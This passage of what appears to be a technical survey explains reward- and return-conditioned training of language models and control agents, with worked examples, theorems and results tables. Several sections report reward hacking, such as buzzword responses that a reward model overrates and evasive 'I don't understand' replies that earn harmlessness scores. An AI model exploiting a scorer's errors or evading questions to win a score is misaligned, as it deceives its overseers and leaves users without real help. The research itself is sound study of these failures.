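Most responses in such a dataset have middling scores on every reward. Few are near the Pareto front, where users will want responses to be, so the second stage creates more responses there.

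1. Pick 20,000 prompts at random. For each, request the maximum score for every reward except one, and a random score for the remaining one.
2. Let the model respond, and score the responses with the reward models.
3. Reject any response that falls at or below a threshold on every reward. The threshold is the 0.7 quantile, the score that 70% of responses don't exceed.
4. Train the model on the rest, labelled with the scores they actually earned, along with some of the original data filtered in the same way.

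The rejection rule is lenient. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 0.7 quantile is about 0.5. The rule rejects a response with scores of (0.2, 0.3) but keeps one with (−1.5, 0.9), because its second score is above that threshold. It rejects 49% of responses (0.7 × 0.7) when the two rewards are unrelated, and only 40% when they are perfectly opposed. This leniency is useful because the responses at the far ends of a Pareto front are excellent in one respect and poor in another.

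### From preference weights to target scores

Suppose a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness a weight of 0.7, and both scores run from −2 to 2. The linear rule uses each weight as the fraction of the range at which to set the target, so the harmlessness target is −2 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.8 and the helpfulness target is −2 + 0.7 × 4 = 0.8.

Linear targets are modest, as the earlier example with equal weights showed. Here, equal weights would give a target of (0, 0), which requests an average response because the rewards have a mean of 0.

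Yang and colleagues derive a better rule from a small optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the amount of reward i that the model delivers, where 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 the top. The best z maximises

w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N, subject to (z₁ᵖ + … + z_Nᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The constraint is a guess at the shape of the Pareto front, and p sets the shape. For two rewards, p = 2 gives a quarter circle. As p grows, the curve bulges towards the corner where both rewards are at their maximum, and the objectives conflict less. For finite p above 1, the solution is

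zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / ( Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)) )^(1/p)

With p = 2, this divides the weights by the length of the weight vector. In the example, the length is √(0.3² + 0.7²), or 0.762, so z is (0.39, 0.92).

With p = ∞, the objectives don't conflict, and the exact solution requests the maximum for every reward whatever the weights, which would leave the user with nothing to adjust. Yang and colleagues therefore modify the rule so that any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum target and any other gets zᵢ = N·wᵢ. Here N is 2, so harmlessness gets 0.6 and helpfulness gets 1.

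| Rule | z for weights (0.3, 0.7) | Target scores | Targets for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.30, 0.70) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| p = 2 | (0.39, 0.92) | (−0.42, 1.68) | (0.83, 0.83) |
| p = ∞, modified | (0.60, 1.00) | (0.4, 2.0) | (2, 2) |

The range in the experiments was wider than in this example. To keep a few outliers from setting the limits, Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and used the highest and lowest, usually around 4 and −4, as the limits. The top request is therefore about four standard deviations above the average, a score that hardly any response in the data would have.

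The rule solves the same problem as the regression of Zhu and colleagues, a year later and without reference to it. The regression's advantage is that it uses returns that demonstrators actually earned. But it needs demonstrators with known weights, which collections of chatbot responses don't include. Yang and colleagues instead assume a shape for the front, and they assume that the obtained reward rises linearly with the requested one.

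### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to act as an assistant, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, with two rewards for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared their method with two that use PPO. The first, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains a separate model for each set of weights. The second, *Rewarded Soups*, trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights.

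For each pair of rewards, Rewards-in-Context achieved a better Pareto front than either alternative. When all three assistant rewards were weighted equally, it gave the most balanced scores. It also worked with an image generator that had to trade off beauty against file size, and with language models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, though larger models generally did better.

Rewards-in-Context may have led on the summaries partly because it started from the original Llama 2. That model wrote faithful summaries before any finetuning, but lost some of that faithfulness when Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate the preferred summaries. Both reinforcement learning methods started from this finetuned model, with a KL penalty to keep them close to it. Yang and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context did better because it kept the original model's strengths.

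The reward models that labelled the training data also graded the results, so the fronts show how well each method satisfies those models, not how well it satisfies people. In some of the published samples, a full weight on harmlessness makes the assistant reply that it doesn't understand the question. That is a safe way to earn the score, and not what most users mean by harmless. (The same control can also request low harmlessness, which is a risk of its own.)

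The difference in cost is large. The table gives the computing time for the assistant task with two rewards and five sets of weights.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, fixed data only | 54 |
| Rewards-in-Context, one round of new responses | 104 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds | 153 |

Multi-objective reinforcement learning takes so long here partly because it trains five models. But training even one of them takes about 295 hours, nearly twice as long as training the full version of Rewards-in-Context, which covers every set of weights.

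Yang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

- Training on the fixed data alone already gave a good front, and generating new responses improved it. They used this second stage for only two of the pairs of rewards, because the first stage was good enough for the others.
- The rejection rule added only a little to the gain from new responses.
- Mixing in original data made no clear difference, though it may keep the training stable.
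- The rules with p = 2 and p = ∞ gave almost the same front, and both beat the linear rule.

The last result suggests that the exact shape of the assumed front isn't important, as long as the targets are ambitious. It also gives only weak support to the theory behind the rule, since two quite different shapes worked equally well.

The method did badly when the two rewards measured similar things. Yang and colleagues tried a pair of reward models trained on nearly the same data, with a correlation of 0.60, and a pair of rewards that measured the length and reading difficulty of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. The researchers suspect that the language model learned to follow one score and ignore the other. This is plausible for the first pair, where either score largely predicts the other, but less convincing for the second, because a correlation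 of 0.35 leaves plenty of responses that are high on one reward and low on the other.

### Directions instead of scores

A user can request a combination of scores that no response to the prompt could earn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to SteerLM in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. Their example is a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no verbosity. A useful summary of the whole play in so few words may not exist, in which case the training does not determine what the model will write.

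Directional Preference Alignment puts a direction in the prompt instead of target reward scores. The direction is a list of numbers whose squares add up to one, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. The numbers work like preference weights, except that they can be negative, so a user can ask for less of something. Unlike a target, a direction can't be out of reach, because some available response is always the furthest along it.

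Suppose the model writes three summaries of the play, and a reward model scores them out of 100.

| Summary | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Total for (0.8, −0.6) | Total for (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 24 | 72 |
| Long | 70 | 80 | 8 | 104 |

The medium summary scores highest for a user who dislikes long answers, so the model trains on it with that user's direction, (0.8, −0.6), in the prompt, while the long summary scores highest for a user who likes them. In each round, the program samples pairs of prompts and directions, has the model write several responses to each pair, and trains it on only the response with the highest total.

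This method filters responses, with a different filter for each user. It isn't hindsight labelling, because the label is the user's preference and a response is a good example only if it beat the alternatives. The program therefore discards the other responses, so the model never learns what bad ones look like.

Wang and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, an open model, and report that users could trade helpfulness against verbosity by changing the two numbers. The model remained competitive with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Verbosity was a sensible objective because, as Wang and colleagues note, both people and models acting as judges, typically GPT-4, sometimes favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. This bias is also a reason for caution about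 SteerLM's score against ChatGPT, since GPT-4 was the judge.

Like any weighting, a direction can't select a compromise where the Pareto front curves inward. Users also can't ask for a particular level of verbosity. They can only say how strongly they want less of it, relative to how strongly they want helpfulness.

### Adding preference optimisation

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps target scores in the prompt but adds a second kind of training. In the first stage, the model learns from responses labelled with levels, such as helpfulness 5 and harmlessness 1, much as in SteerLM. The second stage, a conditional form of DPO, compares responses to the same prompt under the same requested levels and makes the one that better serves the request more likely and the other less likely.

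The second stage treats a response that misses the target as worse, which gives the model a direct signal to avoid it. Pure hindsight training gives no such signal, a weakness that SteerLM 2.0 later addressed with its KL loss.

The comparison also allows requests that cover only some of the objectives. If a user fixes the level of one, training tries to raise the others as high as possible. With plain score conditioning, the user has to choose a number for every objective or leave the model to infer the missing values. Partial requests seem closer to how people would use such a control, since most people who want a safe answer don't also want to specify an exact degree of helpfulness.

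### Later work

Target scores and weights both remained in use in 2025 and 2026. In robot control, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) requests two returns, one for reward and one for safety costs such as collisions. It builds on the constrained decision transformer, a 2023 model that takes both numbers as input and counts both down as reward and costs accumulate. When Wachi and colleagues measured the costs that trained models incurred, some were well above the request and others far below it, so a user who requests the highest cost they can accept may still exceed it.

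They prove that, under certain conditions, the gap has a simple form:

obtained returns − requested returns ≈ (H²/√n) · F(g)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, n the number of recorded episodes and F a smooth random function of the requested returns g. There is also a small systematic error. The conditions include an environment with almost no chance in it and data that cover the request. More data shrink the gap, and longer episodes widen it.

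Because F is smooth, similar requests have similar gaps, so a few trials reveal a lot about nearby requests. Wachi and colleagues use this to search for the best request. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the results of untried requests and how uncertain those estimates are. The program then tries only requests that are very likely to be safe. Rewards-in-Context chooses its targets with a fixed formula, whereas this method tests them on the trained model.

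In 2026, Lee and colleagues put weights in their language model's prompts, while *One Model for All* used what are effectively targets.

Castillo and colleagues keep hindsight labelling but drop the scores, taking their model's control signals from the text of each reply instead. At test time, they compute the signals from a description or examples of the concept the user wants. For comparison, they finetuned another model in the style of SteerLM, on 361,018 conversations, each preceded by a list of attributes and levels. Three years after SteerLM appeared, its format had become a standard baseline.

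## Does asking for a high reward still select for luck?

Return-conditioned training teaches an agent to imitate the behaviour that preceded a high reward, even if the reward came from luck. Asking for a high reward can therefore lead the agent to gamble when chance affects the outcome.

### Requesting 1 and getting 0.1

Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a *bandit*, a task where the agent makes one choice and receives one reward. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.9. The gamble gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time.

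A user who wants the best result might request the highest return in the data, which is 1. The safe action never returns 1, so every episode with that label used the gamble. Given this request, the trained policy always gambles and averages 0.1, although the behaviour policy averaged 0.5. More data wouldn't help, because the labels are accurate and the gamble is the only way to get 1.

Requesting 0.9 would solve this problem if the user knew to do so. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example where no request works, in which both actions yield a reward of either 1 or 0.

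| Action | Share in the data | Chance of a 1 | Share when the request is 1 | Share when the request is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Bad | 90% | 10% | 50% | 98.8% |

The behaviour policy tried the bad action nine times as often as the good one, so half of the wins came from the bad action. Requesting a return of 1 raises the average return from 0.18 to 0.5, but always choosing the good action would earn 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that is worse.

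### When the request is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a theorem about how far a perfectly trained policy can fall short of the request. It applies to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it makes three assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with a probability of at least α.
2. **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else happening is at most ε.
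3. **Consistency.** The request counts down by the reward received at each step, as in the decision transformer.

Then, on average,

requested return − obtained return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The main term, εH²/α, follows from a rough argument. The chance of a surprise somewhere in an episode is at most about εH. If the requested return occurs with probability α, at most a fraction εH/α of the episodes that earned it involved a surprise. A misleading episode can reduce the policy's return by at most H, the largest possible return, and multiplying the two gives εH²/α. The remaining 2εH² accounts for surprises unrelated to the request.

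In the bandit with the safe action, H is 1 and ε is 0.1. The return 1 occurs in 5% of episodes, so requesting it gives a bound of 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2. The shortfall can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, and the actual shortfall is 0.9. The return 0.9 occurs in 50% of episodes, so requesting it gives a bound of 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, and the actual shortfall is zero. Rare returns are therefore risky to request even with unlimited data, because luck may account for most of them.

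When outcomes don't depend on chance, ε is 0 and the policy gets, on average, at least the return the user requests. If the user requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

### Labelling behaviour with its average outcome

One remedy is to change the label. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove that a perfectly trained policy can reliably achieve the outcome specified by a label only if the label reveals nothing about chance events. Given the history and the actions so far, knowing the label must not change the probability of the next state. Returns usually don't meet this condition. For example, the gamble always wins in the episodes where it gave a reward of 1.

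Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average.

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training pushes the first network towards clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help the second network predict the next state.
2. Another model estimates the average return in each cluster.
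3. A policy trains on the usual imitation loss, with these averages as labels.

In the bandit with the safe action, the ideal clusters would be "took the safe action" and "gambled", labeled 0.9 and 0.1. Requesting the higher label would then be right, because it would lead to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks. In a gambling task, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the data come from a player who always plays there and can win by luck. In 2048, a sliding puzzle where new tiles appear at random, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

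| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the decision transformer a score of no more than 0.2, but its table lists 0.80. ESPER scores higher in either case. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve return conditioning, while ESPER's results moved closer to its targets. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be hard to train.

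Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that different behaviours can have the same average return, so a policy conditioned on that average may blend them. They replace the return with a learned summary of the future, z, which may contain information about the agent's later actions but none about chance. Formally, given the history and the current action, z must have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and the next state, so z does not help predict either.

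A user can't write such a summary by hand, so the program samples many values of z, uses a learned value function to estimate the return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. If training is perfect, the policy's average return equals that estimate. On the bandit where no request works, this method came close to the best possible result, while return conditioning and filtering did not favor either action. However, the method requires a value function, which return-conditioned training was meant to avoid.

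*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) shortens the return instead. The same turn can end well or badly depending on how another driver behaves. On predictable stretches of road, the return label counts only the rewards up to the next unpredictable moment. On unpredictable stretches, the model gets no return label and imitates the expert. In a driving simulator, the method's driving score was 5.2 percentage points higher than those of strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points higher in new ones.

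### More rounds don't remove the problem

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that later rounds of upside-down reinforcement learning need not correct earlier mistakes, even though every round collects new episodes. It also proves that a round of training can make a perfect policy worse.

Their example has two destinations, left and right, and one action for each. An action leads to its own destination 60% of the time and to the other 40%. Half of the commands are for left and half are for right. The best policy always picks the action that matches the command, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

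Suppose the agent starts with this policy. It takes the left action in half of all episodes, and in only 60% of the episodes that end on the left. The next policy therefore takes the left action 60% of the time when the command is "left". Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and further rounds don't change it.

Hindsight labelling causes the drop because it discards the original command. An episode that aimed left and slipped to the right becomes an example of how to go right. Russo's result that exact conditioning never makes a policy worse still holds, because its baseline is the behaviour policy for both commands together, which succeeds 50% of the time. Schmidhuber originally proposed this form of the algorithm only for deterministic environments, and suggested using expected returns elsewhere.

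Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, later showed when the loop does work. It converges to an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, and comes close to one after any finite number of rounds if the environment is slightly random. They extend the‌ second result to endless training in two special cases: when the best policy is unique, and when each round mixes in some random actions. They also give examples of more random environments where a tiny change in the probabilities causes a large jump in performance. The general case is still open, and the proofs don't cover errors from neural networks and limited data.

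### A single response involves no luck

None of these experiments involved a language model, and a model that writes one response is in a different situation. Russo describes the state as the tokens so far and the action as the next token. The next state is the old text plus that token, so the transition involves no chance. The model samples its tokens at random, but this randomness comes from the policy, and training can change it. If a response scored 5 because of certain words, the model can write those words again.

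Russo also shows how chance makes imperfect training more costly. Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the successful episodes in the data visit a state and how often the success-conditioned policy visits it. If a trained model's imitation loss is higher than the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of the ideal conditioned policy by at most

√(M Δ / 2)

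Suppose an agent wins whenever a coin lands heads. Every successful episode includes heads, but the policy gets heads half the time, so M is 2. In text generation, the success-conditioned policy matches the choices in the successful episodes, so it reaches each state as often as they do, and M is 1. With Δ = 0.02, the bound is 14 percentage points for the coin and 10 for text.

If the score comes from a fixed reward model, it involves no chance either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem then applies with ε = 0, and a perfectly trained model produces a response with the requested score, provided that score occurs in the data for that prompt.

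### Where chance comes back

How a conversation turns out depends partly on what the user writes next. Imagine a support chatbot whose return is the customer's rating at the end of the chat, from 1 to 5. Opening with a joke gets a 5 from one customer in ten and a 1 from everyone else, while a plain answer always gets a 4. A chatbot trained on these ratings will open with a joke when asked for a 5, and its average rating will then be 1.4.

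Tools have the same effect. If a coding agent's wrong fix happens to pass an unreliable test, hindsight labelling marks it as a success. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where chance matters, but they tested their method only on games, so the case for chatbots rests on argument rather than measurement.

The human rating of a single response can depend partly on luck. In the earlier sky example, raters gave a poor answer a 5 only 5% of the time, but it still made up 8.6% of the responses when the user requested a 5. Averaging several ratings reduces this problem. A reward model can do the same, because it learns from many judgements and predicts how people would typically judge a response, much as ESPER replaces one episode's return with an average.

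Scoring each reply separately also removes the luck in how the user responds, but it ignores what the reply leads to. Li, Nie and colleagues make the same compromise when they shorten the return in driving.

### Errors that can be repeated

A reward model that overrates a text will do so every time, whereas a lucky reward probably won't come again. A language model can learn to write overrated texts and receive exactly the score the user requested. This would fully meet the theorem's criterion for success, which depends only on the score.

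*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a response from a language model that had been heavily optimized for high scores. The prompt asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response names no company and repeats that companies should ensure transparency, integrity and compliance. The reward model used in training gave it 7.1, while a more trusted reward model gave it −0.9.

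Requesting a higher score can produce more responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 2% of the responses to a prompt are excellent and 0.1% are strings of buzzwords. The reward model gives a 6 to half of the excellent responses and a 7 to 1% of them, but it gives every string of buzzwords a 7. If no other response scores 6 or higher, a request for 6 produces only excellent responses, while a request for 7 produces buzzwords 83% of the time.

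### How much does the scorer's error matter?

Researchers can measure this problem by using one reward model in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual set-up, in which a large "gold" model scores responses and a smaller "proxy" model is trained on the resulting preferences. The researchers then optimise for the proxy score and track the gold score. Typically the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a while and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem.

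*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this set-up to test reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

The study did not test reward-conditioned models, but best-of-n is similar, since both methods favour the original model's highest-scoring responses. We can roughly compare how strongly they select by their KL divergence from the original model. This equals log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, and log K for a perfectly trained reward-conditioned model that keeps exactly the top 1/K of responses. If a fifth of each prompt's responses fall in Quark's top band, one round of conditioning has a divergence of log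 5, or about 1.6, which is close to that of best-of-12. Later rounds of exploration move the model further from the original.

A direct test would be to train a language model on proxy scores, ask it for higher and higher scores, and plot the gold score. None of the reward-conditioned language models described so far was tested this way, but some of the studies included human evaluation.

In *Quark*, the same program labelled the training data and scored the outputs in the automatic evaluation, for both toxicity and sentiment. Human raters largely confirmed the sentiment results. When the aim was positive text, they judged Quark's continuation more positive than the original GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Against PPO, they judged it more positive in 16% and less positive in 6%. For toxicity, they confirmed the improvement over GPT-2 but not the small lead over PPO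 on web prompts. A large gain in the program's scores therefore reflected a real improvement, but a small lead was less reliable evidence of one.

*Rewards-in-Context* also used the same reward models to label the data and grade the results. Yang and colleagues found that obtained rewards rose with requested ones, so the model had learned to follow the scores. But obtained rewards would also rise if the model had learned to exploit the reward models' errors. The assistant's evasive replies to requests for harmlessness are a warning sign of this.

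The snow leopard explanation that Ramnath and colleagues got from a weak accuracy reward is a clearer case. That failure was not due to chance, and the model could repeat it as often as the reward allowed.

### How high should the request be?

Raising the bar for success can help at first and then do harm, even without any scoring errors. Russo shows this with a 100-action bandit. One action's reward averages 0.9 and is usually close to that. The other 99 actions' rewards average 0.5 but are often close to 0 or 1. The behaviour policy picks all 100 actions equally often.

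The table shows a simplified version in which the 99 ordinary actions are identical, with rewards that follow a beta distribution whose parameters are both 0.5 (the middle of Russo's range). The first row uses what Russo calls a faithful label, where a reward of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with 70% probability.

| What counts as a success | Chance for the special action | Chance for an ordinary action | Special action's share after conditioning |
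|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Reward above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The policy initially chooses the special action 1% of the time. Conditioning on a reward threshold of 0.8 triples this, because the special action nearly always reaches the threshold and the ordinary actions usually don't. With a threshold of 0.99, an ordinary action is about four times as likely to reach it as the special one, so conditioning makes the policy worse.

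Russo gives a formula for this trade-off. Compared with the faithful label, another definition of success multiplies the immediate improvement in a state by

√(Ĩ / I) × correlation

Here I measures how much the actions' chances of success differ, relative to their average, under the faithful label, and Ĩ measures the same under the new definition. The correlation is between how good each action looks under the two definitions. A higher bar can separate the actions more sharply, but it can also lower the correlation, even below zero.

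The formula covers any substitute for the true reward, so it also applies to a reward model's score. If the highest scores go mainly to texts that the reward model overrates, the score correlates weakly with real quality. The best score to request is then below the maximum, and finding it requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from that model.

Two papers on best-of-n offer related remedies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly for an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality, and its method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where selection should stop. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, since reward models may be accurate only on typical responses. A developer could use these lowered scores as labels in return-conditioned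 training, so that overrated texts would be less likely to get the top label.

### Requesting a level of caution

The user can request a level of caution instead of a score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a model that takes a risk level α between 0 and 1, and judge it by the average reward of the worst fraction α of its responses. (This α is unrelated to the return coverage in the theorem.) With ten equally likely responses and α = 0.2, only the two worst count. With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average.

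This kind of request doesn't select for gambling. In the bandit with the safe action, the worst 20% of outcomes average 0.9 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble, and the safe action is better at every other risk level too.

Liu and colleagues train with a policy gradient instead of hindsight labels, sampling a different risk level for each prompt. They also tried writing the risk level into the prompt, but got better control when the level directly adjusted some of the model's parameters.

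The table gives results on a safety task for a model with 70 million parameters. Each figure is the average safety score of the worst 20% or 80% of responses, and a higher score is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Model trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each risk level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
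| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model did almost as well as separately trained ones, even though its training data did not include these two risk levels. Training only for the broad average, as with α = 0.9, left the worst responses much less safe.

The safety scores in the table come from a learned model, which can make errors, so Liu and colleagues had a different language model, Gemma 4, compare the responses. On the safety task, it chose the separately trained models' responses in 53% to 56% of comparisons, a slightly larger gap than the safety scores suggest. They still recommend human evaluation, because a response that the scorer overrates won't appear among the worst, however cautious the request.

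## What happens when the prompt asks for rewards the training data never reached?

Asking for a high reward can fail even when outcomes don't depend on luck, because the training data may contain very few examples of the highest rewards, or none.

### Return coverage with limited data

Return coverage, the probability P(g|s) of the requested return g in the data, depends on the state s. For a chatbot the state is the prompt, so the same requested return can have good coverage for one prompt and none for another. If the coverage is 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 1,000 recorded attempts from that state to expect one that reached the requested return.

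The theorem about luck from Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumed unlimited data. Their second theorem covers models trained on limited data, with or without chance in the environment. It has two assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** In every state, the return still requested at that point occurs in the data with a probability of at least α.
2. **Familiar states.** The perfectly trained policy visits no state more than C times as often as the behaviour policy did.

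Let L be the KL divergence between the action probabilities that perfect training would give and those the model actually learned, averaged over the states and returns in the data. With episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1,

return of the perfectly trained policy − return of the actual model ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L)

The coverage α matters because L averages over all the returns in the data. If only 1% of the examples have the requested return, the model can be badly wrong about that 1% and still have a low average error. C accounts for the same problem with states, since the model may have learned little about states the behaviour policy rarely visited.

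For a chatbot that writes one response, treated as a single action, H is 1. C is also 1, because the response doesn't affect which prompt the user sent. If L is 0.0002 and coverage is 20%, the model's average reward is at most 0.1 below what perfect training would give. If coverage is 1%, the bound is 2, which is more than the whole range of rewards and so guarantees nothing.

More data reduces L, but slowly. In the paper's bound for a finite set of candidate policies, halving the part of the gap that more data can reduce takes 16 times as many episodes.

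### Good returns can be exponentially rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where the environment is deterministic, yet coverage shrinks exponentially with episode length. The agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, one action earns 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it a tenth of the time. On the poor branch, one action earns 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Any other action ends the rewards.

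To earn 3 on the good branch, the behaviour policy must take the rewarding action three times in a row, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. On the poor branch it must do so six times, with probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. A request for 3 therefore favours the poor branch by about 16 to 1. A request for any other whole-number return that both branches can reach also favours the poor branch.

Only a request above H/2 favours the good branch, because returns on the poor branch can't exceed H/2. But the behaviour policy achieves such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which is one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

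Value-learning methods avoid this problem because they learn from individual steps. The rewarding action appears in a tenth of the visits to the good branch, so these methods need only a modest number of episodes to learn that it earns a reward of 1 and can be repeated.

Long texts can have the same difficulty, even if they get only one score at the end. If the model that wrote the training data gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, about one proof in a million is fully correct. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, 36% are. Starting from a capable language model is therefore a big advantage that early control agents, which often learned from random behaviour, didn't have.

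### The same walks with three different rewards

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by changing the rewards while keeping the behaviour the same. A point moves around a flat area with a goal region in the centre. The recorded behaviour is a random walk that tends to drift towards the top right. The researchers labelled it with three reward functions:

- **Ring of fire:** 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.
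- **Sparse:** 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere.
- **Dense:** 1 inside the goal, falling gradually with distance from it.

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal will probably spend more time in the ring and end up with a negative return. Good returns are possible but rare. With these rewards, neither the decision transformer nor the simpler network of Emmons and colleagues learned to get a positive return. Both also struggled with the sparse reward, but less so, because a walk with any positive return must have reached the goal. They did well with the dense reward, but not as well as IQL, a value-learning method.

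The number of states in the data also matters, not only the range of returns. On a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, return conditioning beat simple value learning, which was unstable with so few states to learn from. The performance of value learning recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

### Follow, level off or collapse

The theorems describe what the data support, but a neural network will produce some action for any requested return. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) studied requests above the best return in the data. Ideally, the agent's return would keep rising with the request. The returns of the agents they tested followed the request up to roughly the data's maximum, then either levelled off or collapsed.

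On three datasets for the Walker robot, the decision transformer's performance always levelled off. The simpler network's performance also levelled off on the medium and medium-expert data, but it collapsed on the medium-replay data, where most episodes have low returns. With so few good examples, the network had little chance to learn how to act when asked for a high return.

The difference between the two models comes from how they receive the requested return. The decision transformer receives returns as separate items in its sequence, so its attention layers can give an unfamiliar return little weight. The simpler network combines the requested return with the state in a single input. To test this explanation, Nguyen and colleagues built a decision transformer that joins each return to its state. This version's results followed the requested return much more closely and fell quickly once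 it exceeded the returns in the data.

So being able to ignore the requested return protects the agent from absurd targets, but it also gives the user less control. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) argues that the original model's returns don't match the targets, and aims to reduce the average absolute gap between them.

Nguyen and colleagues made two changes to training. They showed the model high-return episodes more often. They also took episodes from the top 5%, raised their return labels to at least the highest return in the data, and trained the model to take the same actions as in those episodes. The raised labels are false, unlike ordinary hindsight labels, but they teach the model to respond sensibly when a prompt asks for too high a return, by imitating the best episodes.

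The table shows normalised scores when the user requests an expert's return on every task.

| Model | Average over nine datasets | HalfCheetah, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 64.6 | −0.4 |
| Simple network with the new method | 76.5 | 40.4 |
| Decision transformer | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Decision transformer with the new method | 71.9 | 36.9 |

For the simple network, showing good episodes more often did not by itself stop performance from dropping soon after the requested return passed the highest return in the data. The false labels prevented the drop but didn't make the agent achieve the higher returns requested, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether that is possible.

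Capping every request at the data's maximum may be easier, but it doesn't always give the best results. On Walker's medium data, the simple network did best with a request of 0.8 times the maximum, while on the other two datasets it did best with the maximum. Wang and colleagues, who removed returns from the decision transformer's sequence, note that users generally set the first target above the highest return theoretically possible. This is reasonable only for a model whose performance levels off, rather than collapses, at such high targets.

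### Letting the model propose a target

Instead of repairing the response to an implausible request, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, avoided making one. They trained a single model on recordings of 41 Atari games, made by agents at every stage from beginner to expert. The model reads the screen before the return, so it can learn to predict which returns are likely from there. At each step, the program samples a target R with a probability proportional to

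P(R | the game so far) · exp( κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the return scale and κ, set to 10, controls how strongly the program favours high returns. The scale ran from −20 to 100. Here is how this would work with invented predictions.

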